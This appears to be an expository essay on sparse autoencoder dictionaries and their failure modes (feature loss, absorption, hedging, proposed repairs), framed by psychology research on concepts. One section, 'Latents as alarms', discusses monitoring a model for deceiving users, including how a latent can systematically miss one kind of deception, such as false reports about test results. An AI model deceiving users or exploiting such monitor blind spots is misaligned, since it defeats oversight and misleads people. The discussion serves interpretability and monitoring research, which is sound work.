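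The model predicts that a thing can belong to a combined category without belonging to both of its parts. Suppose that a thing belongs to category A if it has at least two of A's three attributes, and likewise for B. The combined concept has six attributes, so a natural threshold is four. Something with all three of A's attributes and one of B's then belongs to "A that is also B" but not to B. Hampton found this pattern, which he calls *overextension*, in a study of 36 people. He asked them whether each of 43 activities was a sport and whether it was a game. Four weeks later, he asked the same people about "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". As members of the combined category, they accepted 54% of the sports they had said were not games, and 25% of the games they had said were not sports. They made the opposite error, rejecting an activity they had put in both categories,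 only 11% of the time, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. In a 2015 study, Martin Jönsson showed people a video of a man doing two things at once. Everyone agreed that he was smoking and only 39% that he was walking, but 70% agreed that he was "smoking and walking".

These were yes-or-no answers about membership, so they also count against Osherson and Smith's later view that typicality and membership reflect different processes, with logic governing membership. Across several pairs of categories, degrees of membership in the two parts predicted on average 93% of the variation in membership in the combination. A defender of definitions could still say that people make mistakes about membership, as they do with odd numbers, but the mistakes would have to be systematic to fit this result.

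Hampton and Jönsson concede that none of this makes prototypes compositional in Fodor and Lepore's sense, because steps 5 and 6 use knowledge that is in neither prototype. They reply that people need only rules they can apply repeatedly to form endlessly many concepts, and that such rules may draw on general knowledge. They also say that psychologists never claimed that every concept is a prototype. Their reply seems a good answer to the claim that prototypes can't explain new combinations. But the philosophical argument depends on whether knowing that pet birds live in cages is part of the concept of a pet bird or just a fact about pet birds, and the reply doesn't settle that question.

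Both prototype models predict that an adjective will weaken a noun's other attributes. If "brown" makes colour count for more in judging apples, shape must count for relatively less. Andrew Connolly, Fodor and two colleagues found in 2007 that people rate "uncomfortable sofas have backrests" as less likely to be true than "sofas have backrests". But when Jönsson and Hampton showed people such pairs of sentences together, participants judged the two sentences equally likely 60–69% of the time, depending on the adjectives. Most of those who saw a difference gave a practical reason, for example that unripe peaches are less juicy. So people mostly expect a noun's attributes to stay the same when an irrelevant adjective is added.

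### Adding "yellow" to "shovel"

Sparse dictionaries reconstruct activation vectors by addition. If the model's vector for "yellow shovel" is its vector for "shovel" plus a vector for yellow, a good dictionary should keep the shovel latents active and activate others for yellow. This is like defining "bachelor doctor" by combining the conditions for "bachelor" with those for "doctor". *Beyond a Bag of Features* tests whether dictionaries behave this way.

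The researchers first checked that an SAE could pass such a test. They made artificial activations from up to 100 independent features in 50 dimensions and trained ReLU SAEs on them. They compared the latents active on a pair of features with all those active on either feature alone. The overlap was usually between 0.8 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match. Larger versions gave similar results unless the dictionary had far fewer latents than there were features. So an SAE can preserve addition when the activations are sums of independent features, but this doesn't show that a language model's activations are such sums.

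For the main experiment, the researchers wrote 200 sequences of phrases, each starting with a noun and adding up to five compatible adjectives, such as ones for colour, size or condition. They put each phrase into the sentence "This is a ___" and recorded the noun's latent set, meaning all the latents active on its tokens. The loss rate is:

loss rate = latents active on the noun alone but not in the longer phrase / latents active on the noun alone

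If "shovel" activates 50 latents by itself and 15 of those are inactive when it follows "yellow", the loss rate is 30%. The calculation excludes the adjective's own tokens.

In Gemma 3 270M, loss rates were typically between 20% and 60%. They rose with the number of adjectives and often with depth in the model. Results were broadly similar in seven other models with up to 27 billion parameters, where a single adjective removed about half of the noun's latents in the deeper layers. The first adjective usually removed the most latents, and later ones removed fewer at each step.

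### Where the lost latents went

A latent that is inactive at one layer may represent something the model computed earlier. To check this, the researchers applied each layer's dictionary to the longer phrase's activation vectors from all earlier layers and looked for the latents lost at that layer. In Gemma 3 270M, few of the latents lost in early layers had been active before, but about 60% of those lost in middle layers had, usually on the noun. The share fell in later layers. It stayed near 40% throughout Llama 3.1 8B and reached about 80% in Mistral 7B. These figures are rough because a dictionary trained on one layer may be inaccurate on another, and latents lost at later layers had more earlier layers in which to be active.

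The researchers also looked at the lost latents' scores, the values that the activation function compares with a cutoff. They called a score "near zero" if it was between −θ and θ, where θ is the latent's threshold in JumpReLU dictionaries and 0.1 in the others. A score below −θ suggests that something in the new vector points against the latent. Of the lost latents in Gemma 3 270M that had been active earlier, about 80% had near-zero scores on the noun, and only a few had scores below −θ.

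So the adjective mostly seems to have left these latents without enough support rather than suppressing them. But "near zero" covers a wide range. If a latent's threshold is 2, it includes both a score of 1.9, which just misses the threshold, and a score of 0, which means that the latent's direction is mostly unrelated to the vector. In Mistral 7B, by contrast, almost all of these latents were in the negative range.

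In GPT-2 Small, neither range accounted for many of the lost latents. Its dictionaries use TopK, so many of the lost latents may have scored well above 0.1 and still been displaced by higher-scoring ones. TopK dictionaries can't pass this test even in principle. If k is 32 and "shovel" already activates 32 latents, three new latents for "yellow" must displace three old ones. This limit can't explain the losses in the Gemma dictionaries, because after training they use thresholds, which let the number of active latents grow.

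### Absorption and interference

Absorption could cause losses if the dictionary had a specific latent for yellow shovels that fired in place of the general shovel latent. If absorption were the main cause, the Gemma dictionaries should have lost noticeably fewer latents, because they are Matryoshka SAEs, a design meant to reduce absorption. But their losses were similar to those of other designs.

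This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive. The study never compared Matryoshka and ordinary dictionaries on the same model, so a difference between models could have hidden a difference between designs. Matryoshka training also reduces absorption without eliminating it. A better reason for doubt may be that absorption needs a latent for the specific case, and a dictionary with 16,000 latents can't have one for every combination of adjective and noun. It might, however, have latents for broader categories, such as brightly coloured tools.

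Interference could also cause some of the losses. Latent directions overlap, so adding the direction for yellow could push a shovel latent below its threshold. The researchers simulated this by adding random combinations of up to 2,000 latent directions to the noun's vector. In the Gemma models, positive combinations caused losses similar in size to the observed ones in some early and middle layers, but they didn't reproduce the increase with depth. The added vector was always as long as the noun's vector, which could well exaggerate one adjective's effect. Interference therefore probably contributes to the losses but doesn't explain most of them.

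### Three ways to read the result

The model's concept of a shovel may change with context, as people's concepts do. People expect wooden spoons to be large, for example. The increase with depth fits this explanation, because later layers have had more opportunity to combine the noun with the words before it. But being yellow tells us almost nothing else about a shovel, and people mostly expect a noun's attributes to stay the same when an irrelevant adjective is added. If half of the latents on "shovel" described shovels and disappeared when the shovel was yellow, the model's concept would be far less stable than ours.

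The dictionary might instead drop latents that it should keep. This is most plausible for scores just below the threshold, where the model's representation may have changed only slightly. Latent sets don't record activation strength, but weighting each lost latent by its original strength would show whether the dictionary had lost much of the noun's vector or only its weakest parts.

The test may also be too strict, because it counts every latent active on the noun, whether or not it relates to shovels. Some latents may respond to a noun that comes straight after "a", or help to predict the next word, and these could correctly turn off when an adjective comes in between. That would help explain why the first adjective turns off the most latents. The latents that turned off were also slightly harder for a language model to describe than those that stayed active, though the difference was small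 and often within the margin of error.

The third reading probably explains a good part of the losses, but we can't tell from the experiment how much. The experiment does show that a latent set isn't a simple list of an object's properties that each new word adds to.

The wooden spoon example could help separate the three readings. If the model's concept changes with context, its vector for "spoon" should move further towards "large" after "wooden" than after "yellow". If the dictionary is at fault, a probe for spoons should work equally well after either adjective, even when the spoon latent doesn't activate. If the test is too strict, many of the same latents should also stop activating when "a spoon" becomes "the spoon", although the kind of object hasn't changed.

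## Proposed repairs and what each assumes about concepts

Several research groups have tried to remove the holes and splits through training. Each repair adds a term to the loss or restricts which latents can be active together, and each suits some kinds of concept better than others.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced a design named after Russian nesting dolls. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents must rebuild the activation vector on their own. So must the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all 65,536. Training minimizes the sum of the five errors:

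‖h − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h − ĥ₂‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ₅‖²

Here ĥ₁ is the vector rebuilt from the smallest set of latents and ĥ₅ is the one rebuilt from all of them.

The toy model of absorption shows why this helps. In that model, the parent's direction u occurred alone in 20% of inputs and together with the child's direction w in 5%. Suppose the smallest set contains only the parent's latent. If that latent is active whenever the parent is present, the set fails to reconstruct w in 5% of inputs, and its average squared error is 0.05. If the latent is inactive when the child is present, the set fails to reconstruct both directions in those inputs, and the error doubles to 0.10. This increase outweighs the benefit of absorption, which reduced the sparsity penalty by less than 0.000001 in the original experiment.

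On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed an average of one latent per first letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. However, the Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

The researchers also studied a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and women's names. In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer activated on "Lily", which now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue, but also one for female names in general, without such exceptions. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that these failures are "artifacts of myopic training objectives" and not basic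 limits of SAEs.

The design assumes that concepts come in levels, from general to specific. But researchers choose the number and sizes of the levels, so we can learn little from them about how the model organizes its concepts. The smallest set also holds whichever latents reduce the error most. A latent for a common name might reduce it more than one for a general but rare concept such as "marsupial", so a latent's position is only a rough guide to how general it is.

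### When a dictionary is too narrow

The inner sets of a Matryoshka SAE are small dictionaries, which are prone to *feature hedging*. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (*Feature Hedging*, 2025) showed that when a dictionary has too few latents for all the features, a latent mixes in part of another feature that correlates with its own.

In the toy model, a dictionary whose single latent points exactly along u has an average error of 0.05. Adding about 0.24 units of w to the latent's direction for each unit of u lowers the error to about 0.038. This introduces a small error when the parent occurs alone but reduces the error when both are present. When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on features with these frequencies, the latent included about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. Increasing the sparsity penalty didn't fix this. When the two features tended not to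 occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second one.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Worse in | Wide dictionaries | Narrow dictionaries |
| Typical features | One nested inside another | Any that correlate, if one lacks its own latent |
| Result | The parent's latent is silent or weak on some members | The latent's direction includes part of another feature |

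To measure hedging in real dictionaries, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had been hedging, it should lose the part that a new latent now covers. They found some hedging at every width they tested on Gemma 2 2B, from 128 to 65,536, but much more at 4,096 and below. They also added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, which learned to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link to style sheets.

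Hedging could also produce something that looks like typicality. Suppose a bird latent contains a quarter as much of the flying direction as of the bird direction. If every feature has strength 1 when present, the latent's score is 1.21 for robins, 0.97 for penguins and 0.24 for bats. Robins would score higher than penguins even if the model represented both as birds to the same degree.

Absorption subtracts some of the child's direction from the parent's encoder, while hedging adds some, so the two can cancel out. Chanin and colleagues tried this by giving less weight to the errors from the smaller, inner sets of latents in a Matryoshka SAE. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. A weight of zero produced absorption, and a very large one produced hedging. On Gemma 2 2B, several benchmark scores were best when each set had about 0.75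 times the weight of the next larger one. But one choice of weights can't always balance the two effects for every feature, and the researchers expect both problems to remain.

### Trees of latents

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds a hierarchy into the dictionary. It arranges the latents in two or four layers and can assign any latent below the top layer to a parent above it. A child can be active only if its parent is. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss adds up the errors that remain after each layer. During training, the method moves unused children to parents that are often active or whose inputs the dictionary still reconstructs poorly.

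Cao and colleagues argue that nested activity isn't enough to make one latent the parent of another. In one of their dictionaries, a latent for times, such as "morning" and "weekdays", was weakly active wherever a latent for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. The usual test would make the political latent a child of the time latent. They therefore use a probe to locate the child's concept and also require both latents to point towards it.

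On GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and rebuilt the activations more accurately. However, they had more *dead* latents (ones that never activate), and some of their parent-child pairs still failed the direction test.

Other hierarchical designs impose less structure. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses two levels and penalizes the error left by the top level alone, so that top-level latents have their own meaning and don't just route inputs to the level below. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) chooses latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over. When Cao and colleagues tested this method, it reconstructed activations best but had more absorption and splitting than a TopK SAE. A possible reason, based on the toy model, is that a merged latent scores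 1.41 on an input that contains both parent and child, so the method chooses it first and leaves nothing for the parent's latent to explain.

It is risky to assume that everyday categories form a tree. Like some of Hampton's participants, a language model might treat car seats as chairs but not as furniture. The furniture latent would then be inactive on a car seat. If a Tree SAE made "chair" a child of "furniture", the rule would turn off the chair latent too, creating a hole where the model represents the car seat as a chair. Training could avoid this by making the furniture latent respond to car seats, but the latent would then misdescribe the model's concept of furniture.

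In a Matryoshka SAE, the chair latent could stay active by itself. A tree also gives each latent only one parent, although a guppy is both a pet and a fish. If the guppy latent is under "fish", the tree doesn't stop it from absorbing the pet direction. These issues don't matter for first letters, but for furniture, researchers could first use a probe to check whether the model's furniture direction is present on car seats.

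### One latent per concept

In the merged dictionary from the toy model, the two latents' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71. A penalty on similar directions should therefore discourage merging. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) applies one to every pair of latents in a TopK SAE:

‖h − ĥ‖ / ‖h‖ + λ·Σ(dᵢ·dⱼ)²

Here dᵢ and dⱼ are the decoder directions of two latents. The sum is 0.5 for the merged dictionary and 0 for the separate one.

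Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, also consider how strongly the latents activate across a whole batch of inputs. For each latent i, they find the latent j with the most similar direction and penalize:

ρ²·(‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

Here ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if the similarity is negative. The norm ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared strengths across the inputs in the batch.

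In a batch of 100 inputs from the toy model, the separate dictionary's parent latent has strength 1 on 25 inputs and its child latent has strength 1 on 5. The total in brackets is √25 + √5, or about 7.24. In the merged dictionary, the parent latent has strength 1 on 20 inputs and the child latent has strength 1.41 on 5, so the total is √20 + √10, or about 7.63. An ordinary sparsity penalty is lower for the merged dictionary, but this total is lower for the separate one. The factor ρ² increases the separate dictionary's advantage because it removes the penalty when two latents are at right angles.

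Jin and colleagues trained five SAEs of each design on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and about 100 active at a time. The table includes OrtSAE, an earlier design that penalizes similar directions regardless of activation strength. The output score measures how well the rebuilt vector preserves the model's predictions when it replaces the original, and 1 would mean no change.

| Design | Absorption | Output score |
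|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.9597 |

C²R clearly reduced absorption without lowering the output score. Its lead over OrtSAE is less certain, because their absorption differs by 0.016 and the reported uncertainty is about 0.02 for each. Matryoshka SAEs lose very little accuracy here, although Jin and colleagues emphasize that loss.

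These penalties assume that each concept has one latent and that different concepts have clearly different directions. This is reasonable for properties that vary independently, such as a word's first letter and its language, but less so for similar concepts, such as robins and hawks or Tuesday and Wednesday, because a model may represent them with similar directions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

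### Several directions per concept

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* takes nearly the opposite approach and gives each concept a group of directions, much as block-sparse featurizers do. Its argument starts from how many latents an ordinary dictionary needs for a feature with d dimensions. If only k latents can be active for the feature, with k less than d, the number needed is at least:

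C·(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

Here t is the length of the feature's vectors, ε is the largest error allowed, and C doesn't depend on ε. For a three-dimensional feature with one active latent, the exponent is 2, so by this formula halving the error requires at least four times as many latents. With three active latents, three directions are enough for any accuracy.

The main GPT-2 dictionary has 4,096 groups of six directions and, for each input, keeps the 20 groups with the greatest length. Its loss also penalizes the number of directions a group effectively uses, so that a group can shrink to fit a simpler concept. The penalty is only partly effective. On artificial data, it reduced the groups for one-dimensional features from about seven effective directions to about four.

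One test was to predict which member of a category a text mentioned, such as which weekday. Predictions from a single group were 86% accurate, compared with 69% for predictions from up to six latents in the best ordinary dictionary. In a similar dictionary for Mistral 7B, removing the part of an activation vector in the month group's directions cut the probability that the model would name a month next from 86% to 41%. So the model uses those directions, though it can evidently also get the information elsewhere.

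Replacing the original vectors with ones rebuilt from the grouped GPT-2 dictionary reduced the model's predictive performance by 1.3%, compared with 0.3–0.4% for the ordinary dictionaries. Short descriptions of the groups also predicted their activity slightly less well (83%, against 86–88% for ordinary latents), possibly because the groups cover more. One GPT-2 group responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region of its six-dimensional space. This is close to Gärdenfors's picture of concepts as regions. The group therefore has no on-off signal for months alone, so a researcher who wants one must draw the boundary inside the group.

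### What a lower absorption score shows

Almost all of the absorption results above come from tests on first letters. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* also tested ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. The table gives the average absorption, in percent, for GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size.

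| Dictionary | Letters, L0 = 60 | Families, L0 = 60 | Letters, L0 = 120 | Families, L0 = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.6 | 49.2 | 21.7 | 52.7 |
| BatchTopK | 9.1 | 48.8 | 25.3 | 55.2 |
| Matryoshka | 17.9 | 32.0 | 37.5 | 46.4 |
| Subspace-aware | 10.7 | 5.5 | 11.3 | 23.9 |

At an L0 of 60, BatchTopK was best on letters and Matryoshka was worst, but on families Matryoshka was the best of the three ordinary designs and had far less absorption than BatchTopK. The pattern was similar at an L0 of 120, but family scores varied so much between training runs that Matryoshka's lead is uncertain. At 240, TopK was slightly better than Matryoshka on families too. So a design's score on letters is a poor guide to its score on other categories.

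Even the letter results differ between studies. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption on Gemma 2 2B, and Cao and colleagues found they beat TopK on layer 5 of GPT-2. But here they had the most absorption on layer 7. The layer, the amount of training or the sizes of the nested sets might explain the difference.

The subspace-aware dictionary's advantage on families is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers scored whole groups in that dictionary but single latents in the others. If one direction in a group takes over from another, the group's score doesn't change, but the same event in an ordinary dictionary counts as absorption. On letters, where they scored single directions in every dictionary, the subspace-aware one was clearly best at an L0 of 120 but not at 60.

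A lower absorption score can also come from a worse dictionary. When Jin and colleagues applied their penalty to all pairs of latents instead of only the most similar ones, absorption fell sharply, but the dictionary reconstructed activations much less accurately. Absorption scores therefore need to be reported alongside reconstruction accuracy and, ideally, a measure of hedging, which the absorption test doesn't detect.

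None of these tests covers a category's borderline members. Most of the ten families are lists with exact membership, like the months. Animals and colours are closer to the categories Rosch studied, but the test requires yes-or-no labels for them too. The first-letter test also counts only words that a probe classifies correctly, which removes the cases where the model's classification is uncertain. A repair could therefore reduce absorption to zero and still put bookends on the wrong side of the model's boundary for furniture.

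### Latents as alarms

Suppose a company wants an alarm that goes off when its model is deceiving a user. The alarm should catch nearly all deception, whether the model's concept of deception is a definition, a prototype or a set of remembered cases. A gap in what the alarm catches is a failure for this purpose, even if the gap accurately reflects how the model organizes its concepts.

Holes are worse than random misses. Suppose a latent used as an alarm activates on 70% of deceptive messages, and each conversation contains three such messages. If the misses were random, the alarm would miss all three in only about 3% of conversations. But if the latent is always silent on one kind of deception, such as false reports about test results, and each conversation contains only one kind, the alarm would miss all three in 30% of conversations. Monitoring those conversations for longer wouldn't help.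 Average recall can hide this problem, so researchers should measure recall separately for each kind of deception they can think of.

False alarms matter too, because deception is probably rare. If one message in 10,000 is deceptive and the alarm goes off on 1% of honest messages, it will produce about 100 false alarms for every deceptive message. Combining latents can increase the number of false alarms. If the alarm goes off when any of five latents is active, and each is wrongly active on a different 0.2% of honest messages, the false alarm rate is 1%.

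A better way to combine latents is to weight them. If p is the direction of a probe for the concept, the rebuilt vector contains this much of it:

p·ĥ = z₁(p·d₁) + z₂(p·d₂) + … + p·c

Each latent contributes its strength times its overlap with the probe's direction. In the toy model, the merged latent has strength 1.41 and an overlap of 0.71 with the parent's direction, so the contributions sum to 1, the parent's true strength. Absorption therefore does not distort this measurement.

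But anyone with the probe can apply it to the original activation vector, which also contains whatever the dictionary failed to rebuild. Chanin and colleagues cite work by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues in which simple probes detected properties better than SAEs on data both like and unlike the training data, even with very few labelled examples. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) similarly reports that probes and small networks trained on the original activations often match or beat SAE latents when labels are available.

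The main difficulty in training a probe to detect deception is getting labeled examples. Researchers may have to stage them, and the probe could learn to recognize the staging instead of the deception. It may also miss kinds of deception that nobody thought to include. Training a dictionary requires no labels, and a researcher who browses its latents may find a kind of deception that nobody had listed. Martin-Linares and Ling consider such discovery the clearest advantage of SAEs, and *Position* (2025) recommends in its subtitle that researchers use them to "discover unknowns". Researchers can combine the two methods by using latents to suggest examples to label, then using a probe to detect deception.

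### Repairing latents or reading them in groups

Bussmann et al. and Jin et al. argue for repair. If the model uses a general concept, a dictionary that breaks it into pieces hides that concept and wastes latents on near-duplicates. A single reliable latent is also easier to name, trace through the model and switch off.

There is some evidence that repairs help with bias. Bussmann and colleagues trained a classifier to predict professions from data in which profession and gender are correlated, then switched off the latents for gender and checked whether the classifier got better at using profession alone. Matryoshka SAEs did considerably better than the other designs. Absorption could well explain part of the difference. If a latent for female words does not activate on "Lily", switching it off would leave Lily's gender in another latent, where the classifier could still use it.

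A repaired latent is also more useful if it survives retraining. Martin-Linares and Ling trained a series of Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, each time keeping the encoder directions of the latents that seemed to affect the model's predictions most. After seven rounds, they had a core of 197 latents, which they reused in new dictionaries. Absorption was as low as in ordinary Matryoshka SAEs or lower, but the latents became much harder to describe in the sparsest dictionaries. A random core of the same size went almost unused, so the selected directions seem to capture something useful. But keeping these directions fixes only part of each latent's behaviour, because its cutoff and decoder direction can still change.

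Researchers who doubt that a concept has to be a single direction argue for treating groups of latents as the unit. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* builds the groups in before training. Bhalla and colleagues recover the groups after training, but would prefer dictionaries designed for curved shapes. Gerasimov and colleagues' results also support using groups, since the unstable latents they studied were reproducible only as a set. For temperature or days of the week, a group is probably the better unit, because repairing each latent separately would only move arbitrary boundaries.

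Groups, unlike repaired latents, require someone to decide which latents belong together. If a researcher chooses them using labels, the group is a kind of probe and misses what a probe would miss. If the researcher chooses them by how they behave, the group may contain several concepts, as the one for days, months, years and seasons does.

Whether repair or groups work better depends on the category. Repair makes most sense when the category has exact membership and the model treats its members alike, as with words that start with S. Groups make more sense when the model represents a range of values. For furniture or birds, the evidence doesn't yet favour either. Someone who only needs to detect new cases can use whichever method catches the most at a tolerable rate of false alarms, without settling this first.
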